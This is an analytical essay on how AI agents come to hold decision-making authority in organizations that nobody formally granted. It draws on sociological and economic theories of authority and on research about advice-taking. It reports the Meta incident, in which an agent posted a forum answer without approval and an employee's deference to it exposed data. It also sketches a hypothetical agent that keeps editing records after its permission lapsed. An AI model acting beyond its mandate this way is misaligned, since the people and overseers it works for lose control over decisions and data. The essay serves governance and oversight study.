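# How AI agents gain authority in organizations before anyone formally grants it

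## What it means for an AI agent to hold authority nobody gave it

An AI agent is software that takes several steps toward a goal a person has set, choosing at least some of the steps itself. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests and update internal records. In most organizations, somebody has the right to decide which changes go ahead, who gets a refund or who may see which files, and that right comes from a rule, a job or a person entitled to grant it. An agent can end up making these decisions even though nobody entitled to grant it that right has done so. People act on its output and may ask who made the decision only when something goes wrong.

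In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta acted on authority nobody had given it. Jyoti Mann, who broke the story for The Information from internal messages and an incident report, describes a software engineer who asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent did the analysis and then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta classed the event as "SEV1", its second-highest severity level, according to passages from The Verge reproduced in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). A Meta spokesperson told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting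 without permission* reports that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and that Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues that led to the breach. The bad advice was therefore one cause among several, and the press accounts don't show how much it contributed.

The agent's mandate, meaning what the engineer had authorized it to do, was to analyze a question. The Verge reports that only the engineer was supposed to see the reply, so posting it went beyond the mandate. (The Verge also found it unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer later, but such a plan would not have authorized the agent to post it.) The agent's access, meaning what its accounts and credentials technically let it do, was wider and included writing to the forum. The post itself exposed no data. The exposure came through deference, when a person read the answer,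 treated it as sound and acted on it.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, emphasized that last step, telling The Verge that the agent did nothing except answer a question. Clayton also said that the post's footer carried a disclaimer and that the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot. If that is right, the disclaimer did not help. Tighter access would not have fully solved the problem either, because the engineer could have pasted the same wrong answer into the thread by hand. The agent would have overstepped just as far if its answer had been correct, but probably nobody would have written about it.

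### Terms for who decides

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents' common features as some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, toward a goal that a user defines. By this description, a chatbot that drafts a refund email for a clerk is not an agent, but software that looks up the order, issues the refund and sends the email is. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that work over long periods with little supervision, but the problem of authority arises even with a single agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents as able to reason, plan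 and act without human intervention, but the organization using them still decides whether a person is supposed to intervene.

Formal authority is the recognized right to make a decision, and de facto authority is effective control over it, whoever holds the right. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call de facto authority "real authority." In their example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Similarly, an AI agent might cut 200 job applications to five, from which a manager picks one. The manager has formal authority over the hire and makes a real choice, but only among the five candidates left after the agent rejected the other 195. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point that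 an actor who controls which evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right of final approval.

An organization authorizes an agent by giving it a defined right to decide or act. A finance director who records that an agent may pay invoices under $500 from listed suppliers has authorized it to pay those invoices and no others. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record that a principal (the person or body the agent works for) creates by authorizing the agent and can revoke. On this definition, even a thermostat setting is a minimal mandate, since whoever chose it can change or clear it. Unlike a thermostat, an agent has to translate its mandate into intentions and a policy about what it may do, and the paper identifies this translation as one of the first places where delegation can fail. At Meta, "analyze this" may have turned into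 "analyze this and answer it" at about that point, though the published accounts don't establish how it happened.

Official documents sometimes conflate mandate and access. IMDA defines an agent's "action-space", which it also calls "authority" or "capabilities", as the range of actions the agent has permission to take, but then says that this depends mainly on the tools the agent can reach. Mandate and access would match in a well-run system, but suppose the invoice agent's login can also pay a $50,000 bill. The agent then has access without a mandate, a problem we can't describe if we use one word for both. IMDA does recognize the gap in its list of risks, where "unauthorised actions" include going ahead without an approval that company policy requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is about civilizational risk, but it offers a more useful rule for an ordinary office, which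 is to assess what a system may do separately from what it can cause.

Legitimacy is the shared belief that an actor or arrangement is proper and that people should follow it. If warehouse staff work the shifts an agent assigns because everyone accepts that its schedule settles who works when, they regard the schedule as legitimate, even if some of them hate their shifts. A worker who complies because arguing takes too long does not. Much of this belief attaches to roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) observe that a boss may properly give orders to an employee and not the reverse, and they ask whether such norms carry over when an AI system fills one of the roles. Even if they do not, machine outputs can acquire authority through organizational rules without the system holding authority as a human role-holder does, according to *Behavioural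 Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). If the rule is that the warehouse runs on the posted schedule, the rule gives the schedule authority, whatever produces it.

Deference means acting on another's judgment without forming or checking one's own. A clerk who pays an invoice because the agent marked it valid has deferred. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. A clerk with this bias might notice that the supplier's name is misspelled and pay anyway, or never look at the invoices the agent left unmarked. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), ties the bias to a system's good track record. The Meta employee deferred, but it is harder to say whether automation bias played a part, because the press accounts don't show that the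 employee had contrary evidence to ignore.

### Three routes to unsanctioned authority

Deference is the route to authority that needs the least technology. The agent may have no power to change anything itself, but someone authorized to act takes its advice, and the outcome is the one the agent picked. Once this has happened often enough, colleagues may start taking their questions to the agent instead of the person whose decision it is, without anyone having proposed the change. Deference is also hard to detect afterwards, because a system log would show an employee making a change they had permission to make.

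An agent can also inherit access wider than its mandate. If it runs on a person's login, it can do whatever that person can do. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, which is sensible but still allows broad access. If a senior engineer can delete a production database, an agent that the engineer asks to fix a typo would be able to delete it too. "Computer use" agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would, can do nearly anything a person can do at a desk. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* calls it "scope creep" when an agent gains more access rights than its function needs.

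Access of this sort becomes authority only when the agent uses it and other people treat the result as decided. A colleague who finds a record changed under the engineer's name has little reason to ask whether the engineer changed it. Training people to be more skeptical of AI advice would do little here, because nobody knowingly relied on the agent's judgment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes replacing general-purpose credentials with permissions for a single task. Each permission names the resource, the operation, any limits on amounts, an expiry date, the approval required and whether the agent may pass it on. An agent that hands work to another agent should pass on no more authority than the principal meant to grant.

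The remaining route begins with a real authorization that outlasts its purpose. A company gives an agent write access to its customer database for a weekend migration, and nobody withdraws the access afterward. Two months later, while working on another task, the agent starts correcting customers' addresses. Someone did permit it to edit those records, but only for the migration. IMDA notes that current authorization systems typically use predefined scopes, whereas agents need permissions that change with the context and the risk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that conditions may stop supporting an authorization even partway through a task, and argues for a "bidirectional" life cycle, in which an agent's authority can shrink as well as grow. In practice, shrinking it is harder, because withdrawing a permission takes someone's time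 and leaving it in place usually has no visible effect. Meanwhile, the staff get used to the agent correcting addresses and come to think of that as its job.

At Meta, the agent was able to make the forum post because it had access, and the damage resulted from deference. No account mentions a stale permission. Employees were still worried in November 2026, when Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described their concerns that the company's Muse agent, after acting without being asked, could be exposing private data.

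### When deference is reasonable

People routinely defer to pharmacists and to the totals in spreadsheets, and they would get little done otherwise. Aghion and Tirole explain why a boss who can always overrule a subordinate will often be wise not to. If the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly what the boss wants, an uninformed boss who steps in risks choosing something worse. But if the same boss has too many decisions to look into any of them properly, the result is approval of many poor projects, which looks the same from the outside as sensible deference.

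It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because a blind pick could turn out badly for the subordinate too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* stresses that agents, unlike human decision makers, face no penalties and do not respond to career or reputational incentives. A nervous employee unsure of the answer might have kept quiet on that forum. People do post wrong answers on company forums constantly, and The Verge grants that a human could have given the same bad advice. But when a colleague's name is on an answer, readers can infer that somebody thought it good enough to stand behind, and nobody had made that judgment about this one.

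Using agents at all also requires some deference. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment. (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA revised the framework in May 2026, adding case studies and new practices on automation bias, among other subjects.) So deferring seems reasonable when a person has grounds to think the agent does this kind of task well and a mistake would be easy to undo. Deference is unchecked when the person goes ahead without looking even though those grounds are missing or the stakes are high.

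*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a more exact test for approvals. It counts an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the approver needs competence and time. In a busy office, time is the first of these conditions to fail. A manager who faces 300 approval prompts (an agent's requests for consent before it acts) before lunch can click "reject" but has no real chance to use that option well. The employee at Meta, by contrast, apparently could have checked. Clayton said that other checks would have prevented the incident, which suggests that the employee deferred without checking, though a company has its own reasons for blaming a person's carelessness over its product.

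### What would count as evidence of a problem

A high approval rate proves very little about how well a reviewer oversees an agent. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 of an agent's 100 requests. If only the two refused requests were unsound, oversight worked perfectly. If ten were unsound and the reviewer caught two, eight bad actions went through. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know which requests were unsound and check whether the reviewer refused them. One way to do this is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work under review.

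Problems with access leave plainer traces, such as an action outside the written mandate that took effect and that nobody reversed, or a permission that is still live months after its task closed. Anyone can also ask the staff who gave the agent this decision to make. If they cannot identify a person, rule or role, and outcomes still keep following the agent's choices, the agent has de facto authority that nobody granted. This does not prove harm. The agent may be deciding well, in which case the organization could authorize it properly and set limits.

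No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theories of authority can explain why people might obey an agent and predict when, but not how often they do. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing, such as how confident an answer sounds, but the participants usually have little to lose. Usage records cover a large amount of real work and show what people approved, but seldom whether they should have. Interviews and surveys are better for finding out who staff believe is in charge, as far as staff will say. Courts and legislatures decide who is legally responsible for an agent's actions, and that may not be the person who controlled them. Trials of oversight, particularly those with deliberately planted errors, can measure whether a given check catches mistakes.

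Incident reports prove that something can happen and sometimes show how, but they don't show how often, since nobody counts the times an agent overstepped without causing harm. They can also be based on little evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), the public record of the Meta case, relies on one press article. It dates the incident to 18 March, but the article placed the breach in the previous week, so 18 March is probably the article's publication date.

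## Theories of why people obey before anyone has been appointed

No rule required the employee at Meta to follow the agent's advice, and the agent had no way to punish anyone who ignored it. Sociologists and economists have long studied why people obey in situations like that, though nearly all their work is about people obeying other people. Some of it applies quite well to AI agents, and some applies only loosely.

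### Advice, habit and command

Power, influence and authority are close to synonyms in everyday speech, but the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) gave them separate meanings in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*. Power is the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever the reason they can. *Herrschaft*, which the English translation calls "imperative control", is the probability that a given group will obey a given command. The translation uses "authority" only for legitimate control.

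To obey, in this sense, is to act on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content, so being persuaded is not obeying. Weber lists skill in discussion, along with erotic attractiveness and skill in sport, among the things that give people influence without authority. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel also lacks authority over them. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders, expect them to comply whatever the orders were, and supervise the results.

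Suppose an agent marks an invoice as a duplicate. One clerk reads the agent's reasons, finds the earlier invoice and rejects the duplicate. Another clerk rejects it because the agent marked it. The two rejections would look the same in the system log, but only the second clerk treats the agent as an authority. If the agent marked an invoice that both clerks believed was fine, only the second would still reject it. Weber concedes that real cases are not so distinct, and a clerk who skims the reasons and half agrees is probably more typical than either.

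Weber also uses "discipline" to mean obedience that has become automatic through habit. A manager clicking through 300 approval prompts is a better example of discipline than of authority, since the manager need not believe that the agent has a right to decide.

People can regard authority as legitimate on legal, traditional or charismatic grounds. Legal authority comes from rules and extends only as far as the office does, so an agent acting outside its mandate has none. Traditional authority rests on long-standing custom, so a newly installed tool can hardly have it. Charismatic authority rests on qualities that followers see as exceptional, and it needs no appointment because the followers' recognition makes it valid. A leader who fails for long enough is likely to lose it. Weber mentions that a drought or a flood could force a Chinese emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

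The comparison with charisma is loose, because accounts departments don't feel personal devotion to their invoice software. But it does suggest that an agent whose standing comes from apparent brilliance should lose that standing after a run of visible failures. An agent may keep its standing through the same failures if a rule requires staff to follow its schedule, at least until somebody changes the rule.

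### Orders that nobody thinks to question

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company for two decades, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it. He thought people accept an order only if they understand it, believe it is consistent with the organization's purpose and compatible with their own interests overall, and are able to carry it out.

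None of these conditions requires the order to be correct or to come from someone entitled to give it. The employee at Meta presumably understood the agent's answer and thought that following it would help the company. Following it seemed to have no downside, and the employee evidently had the access to do it. On Barnard's account, that is enough for someone to obey, so an employee can follow a bot's wrong answer as readily as a director's correct one.

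Barnard's best-known idea is the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person will accept without consciously questioning them. The zone is wider for people who get much more out of the job than they give up for it, and narrow for people who barely think it worth staying. The economist Herbert Simon later used a similar idea, the "area of acceptance", to define authority. In his definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote at the start of their paper, a worker accepts a boss's authority when the boss chooses what the worker does, but only from within that area.

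An AI agent should therefore gain authority first over matters that people care little about, such as meeting times, ticket labels and the order of a queue. But people judge whether a request falls inside the zone of indifference by how it looks. Changing a permissions setting can look as routine as changing a ticket label, yet it can expose a company's data. Barnard's theory also implies that contented employees will defer to an agent more readily than resentful ones. I know of no obvious reason to doubt this, but it would need testing.

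Barnard's view is obviously weak as a theory of bosses, because bosses can fire people. *The Concept of Authority* says the emphasis on consent is hard to reconcile with superiors having the last word. It suggests that Simon's zone helps to explain how coercion and consent coexist, because people decide on different premises at the edge of the zone than inside it. The objection has less force against an AI agent, which cannot dock anyone's pay. If a warehouse manager disciplines workers who ignore the agent's schedule, the coercion comes from the manager, who has formal authority and has by then at least implicitly backed the schedule.

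Barnard also noticed that subordinates treat orders as coming from above partly because this lets them pass responsibility for the decision to the organization. A clerk who would rather not explain a refusal to an angry supplier can do the same by saying "The system flagged it."

### Rank from small cues

The sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed expectation-states theory from the 1950s onward. It addresses why a group comes to accept one unappointed member's word over another's, which acceptance from below does not explain. The theory covers groups whose members share a task and want to do it well. The members form guesses, often without noticing, about who will contribute most. Those guesses affect who gets a chance to speak, how the others judge what that person says, and who gives way in a disagreement. A member who is expected to contribute more gets more chances to speak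 and so contributes more, which tends to confirm the guess.

Some of the cues behind these guesses concern the task, such as a known talent for statistics in a group doing statistics. Others are general markers of status, such as age, gender or job grade, which group members tend to treat as signs of ability unless they are shown to be irrelevant. In the standard experiment, two people judge whether ambiguous patterns contain more black or more white. Each gives a first answer, sees what the partner supposedly chose, and then gives a final answer. The experimenters fake most of the disagreements and count how often participants stick to their first answer. Participants who believe their partner has higher status give way more often, although the patterns are the same and nobody has put the partner in charge.

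An AI agent gives many cues of competence. It answers within seconds, uses specialist vocabulary and rarely hesitates. If the theory applies to agents, an agent's rank in a team should settle within the first few meetings or threads, before anybody has a useful record of its accuracy. People would then ask the agent first, and a junior colleague who knows better would have fewer chances to show it. The agent's rank should also spread from one task to another. A team impressed by its code may start deferring to it on whether the product is ready to ship, which is a different skill.

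It is unclear whether the theory carries over to machines. In its favor, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reviews decades of research in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even though they knew they were dealing with computers. The chapter suggests that names, voices and organizational roles can attach status expectations to a machine in a similar way, but offers this as a question for research. It also describes an experiment that points the other way. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other, against either a human or a bot. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which one they faced. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when participants were told they were playing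 a bot. Cooperating in a game is different from taking advice, but the word "bot" is itself a cue and may lower an agent's rank.

Earp and colleagues expect that people may begin to defer to an AI system that keeps displaying competence, so that a hierarchy forms without any formal recognition. For example, students whose AI teacher explains things well and notices when they are confused might come to feel a real obligation to hand in their homework when it tells them to. Earp and colleagues also think that most people may refuse to give up important decisions entirely, however capable the system seems. Barnard's zone makes these two expectations compatible, since people could hand over small decisions while keeping those they recognize as large.

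Edwin Hollander (1958) argued that a group member who shows competence and respects the group's norms builds up "idiosyncrasy credit", a stock of good impressions that the member can later draw on to break a norm without losing standing. Newcomers who ignore the norms on their first day have not yet earned any credit. Hollander was trying to explain why leaders seem to conform more than others while gaining status and then have more freedom to depart from what the group expects.

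This predicts that staff will object more if an AI agent edits customer records without a mandate in its first week than if it does so after three months of tidy, accurate work. The agent in the earlier example, which kept correcting customers' addresses after its migration task was over, would have been using credit it had earned during the migration. But Hollander's theory is about people, who change slowly, whereas a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the name. Staff would probably keep their good opinion of the agent, at least until the new model made a memorable mistake.

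(Earp and colleagues use Hollander's idea in the other direction. They suggest that users who feel they have been loyal to an AI system may expect it, or the company behind it, to forgive their lapses, and may be disappointed.)

### How a workaround becomes normal

Credit and rank exist inside a group whose members know one another. *Legitimacy as a Social Process* (Cathryn Johnson, Timothy Dowd and Cecilia Ridgeway, 2006) describes four stages through which a practice can spread beyond the group where it started until people take it for granted.

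Suppose a support team begins letting an agent decide which customer complaints are urgent. In the first stage, innovation, somebody starts the practice to solve a local problem and connects it to things the team already values, perhaps speed. In the second, local validation, the team accepts the practice, either by discussing it and agreeing or simply by not objecting. In the third, diffusion, other teams copy the practice and ask for less justification than the first team did, because the first team's use of it seems to be justification enough. In the last, general validation, people across the company assume that this is how complaints are handled, and new employees learn it in their first week.

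An agent gains much of its early authority because nobody objects, but people who stay silent don't necessarily approve. Johnson and colleagues rely on an older distinction between thinking a practice is right and thinking that everyone else accepts it. A support worker may consider the agent hopeless at spotting urgent complaints but follow its ranking anyway, believing that colleagues are happy with it. If most of those colleagues privately share this worker's doubts, the agent has authority that few people endorse. An anonymous survey could detect this by asking people what they think of the agent and what they believe their colleagues think.

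The four stages also predict when people will lose track of how the agent came to be used. The first team can probably say who started using it and why. By the third or fourth team, people will say they use it because the others do, and nobody will be able to identify a decision to adopt it.

Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy that such a practice might have. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when the support team likes the agent because they now get home on time. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgment that the practice is right, for instance because the agent treats every customer's complaint alike. Cognitive legitimacy comes from people assuming that this is how complaints get sorted and not thinking of alternatives, so it requires no favorable judgment.

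Suchman argues that legitimacy becomes harder to gain but more durable as it moves from pragmatic to cognitive. A bad month could end the support team's enthusiasm if all they wanted was to get home on time, but it would do less damage to a practice that nobody thinks of as a choice. If that is right, taking a decision back from an agent should become harder with time even if the agent gets no better at making it. Managers might unintentionally speed up the process by giving the agent a job title. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that formal structures win acceptance partly by looking the way people expect an organization to look.

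These theories are easier to fit to past events than to test in advance. Much of the research behind them concerns practices that spread between organizations over years, and it is unclear whether the same process can happen inside one office in six weeks. The theories can also make obedience look more principled than it is. Weber points out that people may submit out of opportunism or because they have no acceptable alternative, as when someone follows an agent because the complaint form no longer has a button for disagreeing.

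### A busy boss with full formal authority

Aghion and Tirole explain de facto authority differently. In their model, the boss is entirely rational, has every right to decide, and is not mistaken about anyone's rank. The model requires only that the boss is sometimes uninformed. Economists call the boss the principal and the subordinate the agent, but "subordinate" is clearer here because the model is about people.

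The boss and the subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike. Each would bring the boss some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as useful experience or less tedious work. Doing nothing gains neither of them anything. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing.

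Both then investigate. With probability E the boss learns what every project would bring, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. The boss's favorite project is worth B to the boss, and the subordinate's favorite is worth b to the subordinate. The boss can expect αB if the subordinate's favorite goes ahead, and the subordinate can expect βb if the boss's favorite does. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well one person's choice serves the other.

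A boss who knows the payoffs picks the best project and doesn't need the subordinate's opinion. If only the subordinate knows them, the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, since αB is better than nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e, which is the chance that the boss is in the dark and the subordinate isn't. The payoffs are:

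Boss: EB + (1−E)eαB − the cost of the boss's effort

Subordinate: Eβb + (1−E)eb − the cost of the subordinate's effort

The following example sets B at 100 and ignores the costs of effort. It compares an attentive boss who has a mediocre subordinate with an overloaded boss who has an excellent one.

| | Attentive boss (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | Overloaded boss (E = 0.1, e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's real authority | 0.20 | 0.81 |
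| Chance that some project goes ahead | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Boss's payoff if α = 0.8 | 76 | 74.8 |
| Boss's payoff if α = 0.5 | 70 | 50.5 |

The subordinate's real authority quadruples, while the boss's formal authority stays the same. Whether this is bad for the boss depends almost entirely on α. When the two mostly want the same thing (α = 0.8), the boss loses 1.2 but saves a great deal of effort, which is probably worthwhile. When α is 0.5, the boss loses 19.5. More projects go ahead in both cases, so a company that judged by how much got done would see an improvement even at α = 0.5, where it loses more than a quarter of the value.

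The model also shows why a boss would stop checking. For a given e, knowing everything is worth (1−αe)B more to the boss than knowing nothing. With α at 0.8, that is 60 when the subordinate is mediocre and 28 when the subordinate is excellent, so the boss gains less from checking as the subordinate improves. If the boss believes that α is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, knowledge is worth 55 with an excellent subordinate, but the boss acts as though it were worth 28. The boss is unlikely to discover the mistake, because discovering it would take the kind of checking that no longer seems worthwhile.

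The model may also explain why nobody formally authorizes the subordinate. Formal authority changes which project goes ahead only when both people know the payoffs and prefer different projects. With effort held fixed, giving the subordinate the formal right to decide would reduce the boss's expected payoff by Ee(1−α)B. With α at 0.8, the reduction is 6 for the attentive boss and 1.8 for the overloaded one. Once the subordinate is making most of the decisions, formal authorization would change very little, so nobody has much reason to grant it.

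Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, as does an engineer supervising ten agents at once. When a project is urgent, a boss who trusts the subordinate enough won't check at all, because checking would delay it. If several owners share the profits, each gets only a fraction of the benefit from checking and may leave it to the others. But more owners can improve checking overall if it gets harder so quickly that several people each doing a little works better than one person doing a lot. A boss may also deliberately build a reputation for intervening only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the boss knows what is happening and chooses not to intervene.

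In another model, the subordinate acts first and the boss can reverse the action later, with some trouble. The boss then reverses only the decisions whose harm outweighs the trouble of reversing them. Many AI agents work this way, editing a file or sending a message that someone can correct afterwards. Bad decisions that each do little harm will therefore stand, and there may be many of them.

### Where an AI agent doesn't fit the model

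In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate works harder at investigating projects when the boss is less likely to overrule the result. This gives the boss a reason to supervise less closely. Aghion and Tirole even show that the best-run firm keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. An AI agent doesn't investigate less thoroughly after being overruled, and it improves when the vendor releases a better model or someone gives it better tools. Checking an agent still takes the boss time, but it doesn't discourage the agent, so a boss has less reason to avoid interfering than with an equally capable employee.

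Unlike the human subordinate, an AI agent that has learned nothing may still make a proposal, in the same assured tone. Suppose it always does, and approving such a blind proposal loses the boss L on average. For a boss who knows nothing, approving everything is worth eαB − (1−e)L. With B at 100, α at 0.5 and e at 0.9, that is 45 − 0.1L, so blind approval is worthwhile as long as L is below 450. With e at 0.5, L must be below 50. An agent with e at 0.9 can reasonably get a free hand with ticket labels, where L is tiny, but shouldn't get one with access to customer data, where L could be far larger.

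Aghion and Tirole suggest a partial remedy when one of the projects would cause a loss. The boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides information that rules that project out. This works only with what they call "hard" information, which the boss can verify, and not with a bare recommendation. An agent gives the clerk hard information when it attaches the two matching invoices, but a paragraph about why the invoices probably match is mostly a recommendation.

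Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure even among people. Counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate is misleading, because subordinates learn not to propose what the boss will refuse. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whose favor people in the organization seek. That may work well for AI agents, because employees who have started wording their requests so that the agent will let them through clearly believe that it decides.

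### Does the power belong to whoever configures the agent?

One could object that an AI agent doesn't want authority. It has no career and nothing to gain privately, and it does what its developers and operators set it up to do. Talking about the agent's authority would then distract from the people who wrote its instructions. Shariff (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Authority Resolution Framework*. Drawing on Weber, the paper argues that organizations that deploy agents still have power struggles, but the leverage moves to whoever controls an agent's objectives and the limits on what it may do.

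*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives the objection some experimental support. It describes three levels of control over a commercial AI system. The vendor trains the model, the organization writes the prompts and designs the workflow, and the user asks the questions. An organization can adjust a great deal at its own level but can't undo the vendor's training. Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each, then changed the context to see whether their recommendations changed. Park tested one model, Meta's Llama, before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor trains a model toward values such as safety and honesty. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the new context gave legitimate grounds for doing so. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid as Llama was after alignment training. When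 the models had to rank stakeholders, the training changed which groups ranked highest but did not make the ranking more even.

Park also calculates how hard a default is to overturn, using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, expressed in nats. If a model recommends one of two options 90 percent of the time by default, bringing it to an even split takes a shift of about 0.51 nats. At 99 percent it takes 1.61, about three times as much. A vendor that makes a default slightly firmer can therefore make it much harder for a customer to reverse.

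In Aghion and Tirole's model, the vendor's training helps to set α. Even an agent that has no interests of its own can serve its boss badly if its training favors one group of stakeholders or it misreads its instructions. Park argues that such an agent can gain real authority by setting the options, much like the one that shortlisted job applicants. These experiments measured what the models recommended but did not test whether managers followed the recommendations.

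So the objection is partly right, to a degree that depends on the case. Suppose the finance department instructs an agent to refuse every refund above $200. The agent refuses one for $250, and a clerk passes on the refusal. The finance department made that decision, and the agent did little more than deliver it. Now suppose the department only instructs the agent to be fair, and it refuses a $150 refund because of something in the customer's message. The vendor's training and the department's prompt both affected the outcome, but nobody at the vendor or in the department chose it, and they might disagree with it if they saw it. Weber's definition of power refers to someone carrying out their own will, and nobody had a will about this refund.

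An agent's decision can reasonably be attributed to the people who configured it only if they could have predicted the decision and would have wanted it. At Meta, according to published accounts, an engineer asked an agent for an analysis and the agent posted its answer publicly. Whoever set up the agent's access could have prevented this, which matters a great deal for responsibility, but that doesn't mean they decided to post the answer.

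Most of the sociological theories don't require the agent to want anything. Barnard's zone of indifference is a property of the person receiving the order. Expectation-states theory concerns what a group believes about its members, and Johnson and colleagues' four stages describe how people come to accept a practice, which could equally be the use of a form or a filing system. An agent's ranking of complaints is final in practice if enough people treat it as final.

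Whether such authority is real is a philosophical question. Earp and colleagues note that authority may require the capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. If so, an agent giving orders is like a small child bossing around her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. Earp and colleagues leave this question open and separate it from whether people will act as if an AI system had authority over them. De facto authority, as defined earlier, depends only on how people act.

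The objection matters because the remedy depends on who is deciding. If the finance department is making decisions through an agent's instructions, the organization needs to know who can change those instructions and who reviews the changes. Shariff proposes an audit of this but has not yet tried it out. If the clerks are deferring to choices that nobody made, the audit would find nothing wrong, and the organization would have to change how the clerks review the agent's work. Earp and colleagues warn that providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly acknowledge, while the people operating them take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures. The clerks who passed on the $250 and $150 refusals could both get complaints, although finance wrote the rule behind the first and no person in the company decided the second.

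## Experiments on confident and fluent answers

Expectation-states theory predicts that an AI agent gains rank by seeming competent. Part of this prediction is easy to test, because a researcher can change how an answer sounds without changing its content. Psychologists have run such experiments with human advisors for more than twenty years. There is less evidence on language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, and much of it comes from people answering quiz questions or solving puzzles.

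### How far people move toward advice

In the usual experiment, which psychologists call a judge–advisor design, a person estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a database migration to take 40 hours. An AI agent estimates 60, and the manager settles on 55. The manager has moved 15 of the 20 hours between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

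People usually move less toward advice than they should. The average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either one, so a weight of about 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, is often sensible. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. On this evidence, people are more stubborn than deferential, at least when they have to commit to their own answer first. People who ask an agent a question at work often haven't done that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system more when they saw its decision before forming their own.

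An average can also hide complete deference by some people, which would matter a great deal to a company. If seven people in ten ignore an advisor and the other three adopt its answer outright, the mean weight on its advice is 0.3, the typical result in this research. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* mentions this problem, which Soll and Larrick had raised earlier.

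### When people sound sure

People tend to prefer advisors who sound certain. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks he gave a 70 percent chance of rising rose about 70 percent of the time. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Price and Stone attributed this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

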